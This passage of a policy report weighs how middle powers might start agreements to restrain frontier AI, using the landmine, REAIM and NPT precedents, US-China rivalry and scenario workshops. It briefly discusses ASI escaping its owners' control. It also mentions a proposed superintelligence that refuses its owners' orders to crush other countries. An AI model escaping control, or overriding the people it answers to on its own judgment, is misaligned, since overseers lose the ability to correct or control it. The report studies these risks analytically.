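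The strongest promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which outside testers rarely see. The promise would be valuable if someone checked it. The French and Dutch versions of the text list verification among the urgent priorities, but the version published in Ottawa omits the word.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), led by Norway and Finland and published seven weeks earlier, is more demanding. It calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it when it appeared. The signatories included Canada, Germany, Ireland, Singapore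 and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain, France, Japan or India. No companies signed it, whereas several leading developers backed the Paris Call, which asks less of them.

France has shown that it can deal with China, which signed the declaration of the February 2025 Paris AI summit when the United States and Britain refused. France's weakness is that it has its own developer, Mistral, to promote. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose AI models out of the EU's AI Act, which would have suited Mistral. They failed, and Mistral now has to obey the Act. EU law therefore holds France to a burdensome commitment that its government had resisted.

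Canada's case rests more on reputation. Kalash and Webb argue in *Should Canada Lead a Global Middle Power Trade, Security and Digital Alliance?* that other countries see Canada as a trusted convenor, and they cite its work on the landmine treaty. They also sensibly suggest that universities lead the early stages, because a proposal from governments might bring reprisals. However, a state that needs universities to go first is not yet ready to make binding commitments.

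BetaKit reports that at the G7 summit in June, Carney agreed with a suggestion from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that the United States could lead an AI coalition. This may be realistic, since a coalition that included the United States would cover most frontier developers. But China would have little reason to regard Canada as neutral if Canada joined such a coalition.

The table gives rough judgements on all four states.

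| | Singapore | Britain | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a pause help it catch up? | Hardly | A little, if Google DeepMind counts as British | Yes, through Mistral | A little |
| Relations with the leaders | Good with both | Close to the US, wary of China | US ally with some access to China | Dependent on the US, strained with China |
| Technical competence | High for its size | Best public testing | High | Strong research |
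| Relevant record | Singapore Consensus | Bletchley summit | Paris summit and Paris Call | Landmine treaty |
| Has it bound itself first? | No | No | Partly, through EU law | No |

No state is strongest on every criterion. Singapore looks the least self-interested and has the best relations, Britain has the most expertise, and France has accepted the most legal obligations. A joint initiative could combine these strengths, for example with Singapore hosting the talks and Britain supplying the tests.

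### Sovereign and military AI

Most of these governments also want AI of their own. Canada's national strategy, *AI for All*, published in June 2026, aims to reduce the country's dependence on American companies and expand a technology alliance with Germany and others. Marijan argues in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that the strategy treats AI largely as a domestic economic matter. She wants the government to spell out what "Canadian values" require and how it will uphold them when they conflict with financial interests or outside pressure.

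A programme of this kind has mixed effects on trust. It gives a state engineers who understand the technology and data centres that it can open to inspectors, and it means the state gives up something real when it promises restraint. It also raises the suspicion that the state wants others to slow down while it catches up. A Japanese-language model for hospitals should worry nobody, but a national project to reach the frontier should worry other states unless the government commits from the start to stop at the same limits it proposes for them.

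It is harder for a middle power to be a credible initiator on military AI, because governments rarely let outsiders inspect it. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Britain and France were among them, though in 2022 both had joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They seem to accept the principle but object to others setting conditions. The United States and China could take the same position on the Manchester Compact. Burnham's demand that humans always keep control would be more persuasive if Britain accepted outside rules for its own arsenal.

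### The Ottawa treaty

By 1996, years of talks on landmines had produced only weak restrictions, because decisions required consensus and the great powers did not want a ban. In October of that year, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every willing government to return within 14 months and sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

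The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty, but it still grew to 166 members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. It may also have influenced countries that stayed out. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States stopped producing these mines, used them only in one isolated incident after the treaty took effect, and gave more than any other country towards clearing them. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaty, since the US government also had its own doubts about the weapon.

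The United States has since abandoned its earlier restraint. In 2024 President Biden agreed to send banned mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the existing limits on where American forces could use them.

Some members have also left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. Ukraine, which cannot legally withdraw while at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

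Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. MAG, a British demining charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres of land and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025.

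The withdrawals matter for judging promises about AI. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 and was leading the call for control of frontier AI by September. Estonia and Latvia signed that call too. All three governments had kept a burdensome promise for years and gave it up, after the six months' notice the treaty requires, when they judged that it put them in danger. A state that limited its AI while a hostile neighbour did not might do the same.

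### REAIM

The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. Each summit has produced a voluntary text on how armed forces should use AI.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
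| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the Spanish summit, but most left without endorsing its declaration. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including those of Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and both founders.

The text was still mild. It asked states to affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI, test systems properly and share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The text omitted three of the five main recommendations of an expert commission that REAIM had set up, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

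Relations between states seem to explain the drop better than anything in the text. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quotes delegates as saying that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS also mentions worsening US-China relations, fears that the United States would annex Greenland, and a delay of several months that made the process lose momentum.

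The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the summits, have kept working on the issue. They sponsored two UN resolutions on military AI, the second of which provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. But nobody had agreed to host a fourth summit when the third one ended. In 2023 they were credible enough to get both leading AI powers to endorse a text, but they had no means of keeping that support.

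### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that states with nuclear weapons should not give them to others. Ireland had no nuclear programme and belonged to no military alliance. It had also shown some independence in 1957, when Aiken annoyed Washington by voting for the UN to discuss whether Communist China should take China's seat.

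Aiken withdrew his first draft for lack of support and returned with a new version each year. In 1959 the United States voted for it and the Soviet bloc abstained. In 1960 the Soviet Union voted for it and the United States abstained. The 1961 version, which also asked other states not to acquire nuclear weapons, passed unanimously.

The treaty took several more years, mainly because the Soviet Union wanted to rule out American plans to share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies. The two superpowers put forward identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Ireland was not on the committee that negotiated it. Aiken was the first to sign in Moscow, as a mark of respect for his part in the treaty's origins.

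Nearly every state has since joined the treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, since American protection also persuaded allies such as Japan and West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons.

Ireland gave up little by forgoing nuclear weapons, much as a middle power would today by promising not to train frontier models. Sweden gave up more, because it had spent years on research towards a bomb before it abandoned the option and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland contributed a text that neither superpower could dismiss as a trick by the other. It did not have to prove that it would make sacrifices, because the treaty's success depended on states that could build a bomb.

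### Which precedent AI resembles

Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ireland were all reasonably trusted, so the quality of the initiator doesn't explain why these three efforts turned out so differently. The efforts differed in who had to change their behaviour and what they got in return.

Under the landmine treaty, a country that cleared its own fields made its citizens safer, whatever the great powers did. Most armies could also manage without landmines, although Russia's neighbours later decided that they needed them. REAIM depended on the leading military powers restraining themselves but offered them nothing in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed the heaviest obligations on countries without nuclear weapons, and it gave the United States and the Soviet Union fewer nuclear rivals, which both wanted.

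A limit on ASI currently looks most like REAIM. Nearly all the restraint would have to come from American and Chinese developers, and their governments may see it as a loss. If those governments stayed out, middle powers could not make up for their absence. Members of the landmine treaty partly did so by clearing their own land, but a country cannot remove a danger that someone is building elsewhere. Shared testing and incident reports are closer to the landmine case, since each member gains something from its own efforts.

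An agreement to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China might both welcome a rule against publishing the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Middle powers would then carry much of the burden, because open models are their main alternative to buying from the leaders. The 1968 treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power and good-faith negotiations on disarmament in exchange for their restraint. The nuclear powers have kept the second promise poorly, and the nine nuclear-armed states still have about 12,000 warheads. An initiator that also wanted limits on the leaders would need to secure them in the same agreement.

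AI differs from all three cases in a way that could help an initiator, because an ASI might escape the control of the army that owns it, whereas a landmine or a warhead does not. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to believe this, a trusted outsider with a draft ready could be very useful to them. Aiken had his first draft ready four years before the Cuban missile crisis and ten years before the treaty opened for signature, but AI is improving so fast that an initiator is unlikely to have ten years.

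## If rivalry between the United States and China hardens, or gives way to a deal

A middle power that starts an AI agreement needs the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, to tolerate it and eventually join. Their willingness depends partly on their relations with each other. In 2026 they compete hard over AI, but most other states can still do business with both. The rivalry could harden until each treats other states' dealings with its rival as disloyalty, or the two could reach a deal between themselves.

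### The present rivalry

A Brazilian company can pay for an American model and download a Chinese one. Singapore can invite American and Chinese researchers to the same meeting. The United States and China even trade in AI chips. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under American licences, but has ordered few as it builds up its own supply.

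This position is uncomfortable for middle powers, and the June cut-off happened while they were in it. But it leaves them free to buy from either side and to propose rules without either's permission. Early cooperation depends on the freedom to propose rules, which would probably shrink first if the rivalry hardened.

### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

The United States started Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). After a second summit in June 2026, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's list of members includes India, Germany, Norway, Finland, Kazakhstan and the United Arab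 Emirates.

Members of Pax Silica can take part in shared AI investments, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a source of business for European companies as well as security. Bean defends the group but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

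At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement has no legal force, but a signatory that later proposed binding limits on AI training would have to explain how those limits were consistent with it.

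Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the following month. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post describes it as a rival to the American group and a way to promote Chinese open-weight models. China's openness may have limits, since the same report says Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best models.

In August Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both the American group, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that it was the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica and also signed WAICO's founding agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*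 similarly says that the country needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. Kazakhstan mainly offers the United States minerals.

### The draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the June statement. It told them to "choose deliberately", and warned that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways", and that countries which also joined the Chinese organisation would lose their place in Pax Silica.

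It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first, and the department declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington objected to politicising technology. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese observers thought the policy would fail and might split the world's AI supply chains.

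According to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both groups. Kazakhstan's embassy did not answer Reuters, and there is no sign that the country has left either group. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the two partnerships as an asset. Kazakhstan may have judged that the United States wants its minerals too much to expel it. If so, the American threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would also hurt the United States.

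The letter would have demanded little of most of the other recipients, because none of them had joined WAICO, as far as Reuters knew. Its wording matters more broadly because American officials could easily say that the expectations in a treaty limiting AI training conflicted with their own, even if Norway or Singapore proposed it rather than China.

So far they do not seem to have taken that view. Finland and Norway, which led September's call for control of frontier AI, belong to Pax Silica, as do Germany, Singapore and the Emirates, which signed the call. Two months after the call, the United States was still admitting some of these governments to a closer group within Pax Silica. The Korean news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026) lists the Emirates among the first to sign a new San Francisco Declaration and says Germany was due to sign a week later.

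### How a harder rivalry would narrow the choices

The San Francisco Declaration shows how the narrowing could begin. Its signatories promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile power a significant military or intelligence advantage. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat this as a shared task and plan working groups to carry it out. Governments that regard AI as a military asset have reason to control who studies it as well as who buys it.

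American chip policy is moving the same way. In November a new Commerce Department rule tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A host government that defied the rule to keep its Chinese customers would risk its own supply of American chips.

A close ally may now get an American model earlier than others, but any ally can lose access overnight, as in June. If the rivalry hardens, access would depend on loyalty. Washington could make early access conditional on buying no Chinese models, sharing no test results with Beijing and voting with the United States on AI at the United Nations. China could set similar conditions for states that rely on its models or minerals.

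If the rivalry hardened, bringing the two sides together as a neutral host would start to look like disloyalty. Suppose Singapore invited American and Chinese experts to compare ways of testing models for hacking skills. This is useful safety work today, but under a strict reading of the San Francisco Declaration it could count as helping China get more out of its models. Beijing might also be suspicious of Singapore for helping to found Pax Silica.

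The race would become more dangerous over the same period, because the United States and China would each know less about what the other was building, have fewer contacts on the other side to ask, and care more about relative gains. Middle powers would therefore want an agreement more, even as they became less able to seek one.

Let B be the value of a successful agreement to a middle power, q the chance that its efforts succeed, and L the favour it loses with its patron by seeking one. Seeking an agreement makes sense if q × B is greater than L.

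| | Value of an agreement (B) | Chance of success (q) | Loss of favour (L) | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rivalry | 50 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder rivalry | 80 | 0.1 | 15 | −7 |
| Harder rivalry, work the patron accepts | 80 | 0.1 | 5 | 3 |

The figures are invented. In the second row the agreement is worth much more than before, but a sensible government no longer pursues it, because its chance of success would have to be almost 19 per cent to justify the risk. This is another reason to move early, but an angry patron can also punish states for staying in an agreement they joined in better times, which weakens the argument.

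The last row is more encouraging, and at least one kind of work might fit it. The United States wants to know where AI chips go so that it can keep them from reaching China, and a safety agreement would need the same records. Pax Silica members could build a shared register of chips with American approval, and negotiators could later use it for a safety agreement. However, China would see the register as a weapon against it and would want changes before trusting it.

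A harder rivalry would also give some allies more influence. Washington would place more value on Dutch and Japanese support for its export controls, and the two governments could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed testing of American models before release. But they would be using that influence within the American camp rather than to bring the two camps together.

### Scenarios from a workshop in Ottawa

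If rivalry continued until someone built ASI, a middle power's options would depend on how many others had it. The fullest discussion of this is in *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. It is the organisers' account of a workshop that CIGI held on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry took part.

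The scenarios combine three unknowns: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Five possible speeds, two levels of control and three possible numbers of developers give 30 combinations. The workshop used five of them, all set in 2030.

People can control ASI in two of the five scenarios. In one of these, "Hypercompetition", several ASI systems belong either to the American and Chinese governments or, in another version, to five companies, two in each of those countries and one elsewhere. No owner is confident of defeating the others without terrible losses. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this could settle into a stable standoff, but they see a high risk of war through miscalculation first. Participants compared the scenario to the Cold War, and some expected the leading countries to annex territory.

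In the "Hyperpower" scenario, there is only one ASI. Its owner uses it to hold back every competitor and becomes, in effect, all-powerful. The participants' main fear was that, shortly before this happened, a rival would start a nuclear war to stop the leader while it still could. They also worried that the owner might pretend to destroy its ASI under an agreement and carry on in secret.

The table below shows what each scenario would mean for a middle power. The first two rows follow Cass-Beggs and da Mota, and the last two are inferences from their recommendations.

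| | Hypercompetition | Hyperpower |
|---|---|---|
| Who has ASI | Two governments or about five companies | One government or company |
| Main danger | War by escalation or mistake | Permanent rule by the owner |
| What a middle power could do beforehand | Help to set up warning channels, monitoring and limits on military AI | Press for an agreement on who may build ASI and who would control it |
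| What it could do afterwards | Carry messages, share information, bargain with more than one owner | Hope for fair treatment |

In hypercompetition, a middle power remains somewhat useful because rivals that fear a mistaken attack need someone to pass on warnings. It may also still have something that one rival wants to keep from another. Under a hyperpower, it has nothing to trade. Only arrangements made in advance could help it, and only if the hyperpower kept to them.

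The participants' reactions suggest how an American ally might behave. Those who discussed a Chinese hyperpower could name no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Several thought an American one would be less dangerous because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, the suggestion was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI". This is the Vassal's Wager, and participants suggested it while President Trump was talking about annexing Canada. The views of thirty people in Ottawa cannot be generalized to other middle powers, and a similar group in Jakarta might have feared the two outcomes equally.

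Another scenario, "Precarious Precipice", is closer to the present. In it, AI is very capable but has not reached human level in everything, and one discovery could change that. Participants said one of its main risks was that middle powers would be caught between competing blocs. The organisers imagined that by 2030 such AI would complete programming tasks that take an expert several hours or days. METR measured up to 27 hours in November 2026, so this part of the scenario has arrived about four years early.

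Cass-Beggs and da Mota refer readers to a similar exercise by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which published five scenarios in July 2025. Two of them match the directions the rivalry could take: "Arms Race" follows a contest between the United States and China for the advantages of advanced AI, and "Diplomacy" follows an attempt to manage its dangers by negotiation. A middle power that had tested ways of inspecting data centres would be better off in both scenarios. Negotiators could use the methods immediately in "Diplomacy", and would have them ready in "Arms Race" if a crisis changed the leaders' minds about negotiating.

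Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, such as reporting AI incidents, which help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", such as the ability to enforce a worldwide ban on ASI, which matter in only one. They recommend starting on both kinds now, because a bet that takes years to prepare is useless if governments wait to see which scenario they are in.

These exercises can show whether a plan works only in the future its author expects. A strategy of staying on good terms with Washington, for instance, looks much worse if China builds ASI first. But the exercises don't measure how likely any scenario is. The Ottawa organisers chose extreme cases because governments had neglected them. They consider it very unlikely that people could control an ASI built by 2030, but included two scenarios out of five in which people do, because some companies and governments are counting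 on it.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The rivalry could also give way to a deal, and the two presidents have taken some steps towards one. Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026 and urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But they agreed to create a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a danger common to both countries but expected them to keep competing.

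Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". This goes further than the understanding of November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety rules, and says that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it.

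The understanding between Trump and Xi so far does little to meet the three tests of a tight agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out nine days later that neither side had explained how it would work. Nobody has said which actions count as major, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, and would not stop anyone from building ASI.

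The meeting did not end the competition either. The Commerce Department had announced its tighter chip rules three days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. Bessent said that keeping an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both leaders are continuing the race, but they seem to be trying to make it less likely to start a war.

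The understanding on AI came out of two-way talks, and other governments had no part in it. These included Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which all belong to the group that was meeting in Shenzhen. After the September meeting, García Herrero (2026) complained in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither leader meant to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, was not in the conversation. Vladimir Putin was the third leader with a prominent role. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports agreements among the three on energy and nuclear risks, subjects on which Russia is hard to leave out.

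### Whether a deal would leave middle powers a role

The United States and China could achieve most of the aims of a safety agreement by limiting themselves. They hardly need anyone else for a narrow deal like the one in Shenzhen, because a country like Singapore has no say in whether an American general approves a drone strike.

If the United States and China made a deal to stop ASI, they would need restraint from countries such as South Korea and France, whose developers might otherwise catch up. They would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to help track new chips. The deal would fail without these middle powers, but their only role might be to obey it.

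The leaders could easily write rules that suited themselves. They might forbid anyone else to train large models, or trade away a third country's interests for a concession on something unrelated to AI. Suppose each leader gains 10 from a deal and ten other states lose 3 each. Both leaders would sign it, although the world would lose 10 overall. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn of something similar on a larger scale, a lasting duopoly in which two owners of ASI live peacefully with each other and dominate everyone else.

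Even so, a middle power like Canada might be better off with an unfair deal than with an unrestrained race, if the deal reduced the chance of war or of losing control of AI. It would do better still if it had its own terms ready. The standards that Britain's institute is preparing could serve as those terms at the G20 summit in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

The most promising role for middle powers is in verification. Neither the United States nor China would happily admit the other's inspectors to its best data centres, but each might admit inspectors from a country it did not fear. Suppose American intelligence alone would detect Chinese cheating 30 per cent of the time. If cheating is worth 10 units to China, the penalty must exceed about 33 units to deter it. Suppose outside inspectors would also find 60 per cent of violations and honestly report 80 per cent of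 those, exposing 48 per cent of cheating. If the two sources are independent, the chance of detection rises to about 64 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.52), and a penalty of 16 units is enough.

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 set up a commission from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to check that neither side brought in new weapons. Each side had nominated two of the four and distrusted the other two, and the American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956. Inspectors for an AI deal would work better if both sides accepted all of them than if each side chose half, but few states with the necessary skills would be acceptable to both. Britain's intelligence ties to the United States would count against it, as they do when it offers to convene talks.

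In the mid-1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, which had suspended its own tests, was receptive, but the United States wanted to continue testing and declined. A good offer of verification removes one excuse for refusing an agreement, but leaders who do not want an agreement can still refuse.

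Middle powers would find it harder to act as guarantors, who promise to respond if either side breaks the deal. They could not punish a superpower by force, but they could agree in advance to stop supplying whichever country cheated. That penalty would hurt the United States but hardly affect China, because American companies rely on chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, while China already does without the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines. To make the guarantee fair, suppliers would have to sell more to China so that they had something to withdraw, and American security officials would object to that.

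### A leader that restrains itself

A third possibility is that one state pulls ahead and tries to reassure the others by limiting its own power. It would do so partly out of self-interest, because a rival that fears domination less is less likely to attack first.

The logic resembles that of the other bargains. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader abused its position and 30 by attacking. It will attack if it thinks the chance of abuse is above 30 per cent. The leader could prevent the war by lowering that estimate from 50 to 20 per cent, but speeches alone would not achieve this.

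As a stronger measure, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest placing ASI under an organisation whose members include rival military powers, so that if one tried to seize the system, the others could retaliate. They argue that this would also protect the leading country's own citizens, because courts and elections might not stop a president or company that also controlled the army from misusing so powerful a tool. Forethought's idea of a superintelligence that refuses orders to crush other countries has the same purpose, but relies on the machine's design instead of a balance of power.

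The political scientist John Ikenberry has similarly argued that the United States bound itself after 1945 to institutions such as NATO, which gave weaker allies some say and made its dominance easier to accept. But it needed those allies against the Soviet Union, and they would have noticed if it had stopped consulting them. A state with ASI might need no allies and could hide much of what it did. It would have to accept restraints earlier, while it was ahead but others could still enforce them, which is also when its own officials would be most afraid of losing the lead.

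Middle powers could not supply the military balance that such an organisation depends on, but they could ask for seats in it, provide its inspectors, and support the leading country only if the organisation is created. Their support matters most while the outcome of the race is uncertain, so they would have to ask before anyone knew which country would need restraining.

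## If the world splits into several blocs

In the scenarios of a harder rivalry and a deal between the leaders, the United States and China remain the two centres of AI. The world could also split into three or more blocs, each relying on its own AI and following its own rules.

### How fragmentation differs from rivalry

Fragmentation here means that more countries develop advanced AI, alliances weaken, blocs adopt incompatible rules, and no forum remains that every bloc accepts. For example, a European bloc might require hospitals to use models that have passed European tests and run on European computers, while India and the Gulf states each set different conditions.

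In a two-sided rivalry, a deal between the United States and China could cover nearly everyone who builds frontier AI, because each leads a camp and can speak for much of it. In a fully fragmented world, the same deal would leave out developers in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Middle powers would then face less pressure to choose a side, but anyone seeking a worldwide agreement would have to persuade more governments.

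The four changes need not happen together. Alliances could weaken and rules diverge while two countries still did almost all frontier training.

### What could cause it

Bego (2026) argues in a Chatham House paper, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, that the AI market may become multipolar. The paper describes growing investment in military AI, closer ties between AI companies and their governments, the pursuit of sovereign AI, and doubts about whether spending on frontier models will pay off.

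Distrust of the United States drives much of the demand for sovereign AI. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, an American satellite internet service, to get a minerals deal. Three American companies hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud storage market, so European governments could see that Washington might threaten them in the same way. In a poll in March 2026, three months before the Anthropic cut-off, 86 per cent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to important technology.

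Bego expects more governments to pay a "sovereignty premium" by accepting a higher price or poorer performance from a supplier they trust. Eutelsat, a European satellite company, has a less mature network than Starlink but has won new orders, including one from Greenland.

Choosing a domestic model can make sense even when an American one is better. Suppose the American model is worth 10 units a year more to a government, and losing access to it would do 100 units of damage. The domestic model is the better choice if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 10 per cent. If the American model's advantage grows to 40 units, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. The incentive to fragment therefore weakens as the advantage of frontier models grows.

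Open-weight models make sovereign AI cheaper because a country can adapt a published model instead of training one from scratch. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge University (2026) recommends supporting open-source development to reduce dependence on foreign companies. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing may restrict access to future ones, which would leave a bloc that built on them with only the versions it had already downloaded.

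Military demand could also support new AI industries. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capitalists in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego points out that Silicon Valley grew out of Cold War defence contracts. But much military AI is for drones and other specialised uses, so this money could build strong national industries without producing a rival to OpenAI. Military funding could also leave more AI outside safety rules, since the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems.

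Bego's last cause is a possible crash in the value of AI companies, which could shift investment towards cheaper models and give smaller countries access to cheap equipment and unemployed engineers. The spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft show no sign of this so far.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, agreed on 16 September 2026 to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that serves businesses and government agencies. According to Cohere, the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees. The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it.

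*Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the German retailer Schwarz Group plans to provide €500 million, and that a consortium backed by the Canadian government could invest another $3 billion. Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion a year earlier. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) links the merger to a growing sense among American allies that Washington's interests no longer match their own.

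The merger is good evidence that companies and governments will pay for alternatives to American AI, but weak evidence that those alternatives will reach the frontier. Cohere's revenue last year was only $240 million. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has moved from frontier models to software that helps customers use AI. Even if all the proposed money arrives, it will total about $3.6 billion, less than the four American firms plan to spend in two days.

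### Why computing power points the other way

Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An August 2026 chart in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* attributed nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models to the United States and China. The chart covers only selected models, so it could miss some work elsewhere.

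Mistral's new French cluster shows how hard it is to keep up. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 13,800 of Nvidia's latest chips there, nearly 14 per cent of those it has tracked in operation worldwide. But developers are installing or have announced almost two million more, which would reduce Mistral's share to about 0.7 per cent. Many of the announced chips may never arrive, but Mistral would still need to expand enormously to keep its present share.

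Bego leaves AGI out of the analysis and assumes fairly steady technical progress. The leaders could pull further ahead if AI does much of the research. Much cheaper training methods, one of the dangers in Barnett's paper on the closing window for restraint, could instead narrow the gap and quickly create many new developers.

The evidence suggests that over the next few years there will be many different sets of AI rules but few frontier developers. This would complicate a safety agreement, because two countries would have to accept most of the restraint while half a dozen blocs might each insist on different terms.

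### RAND's eight scenarios

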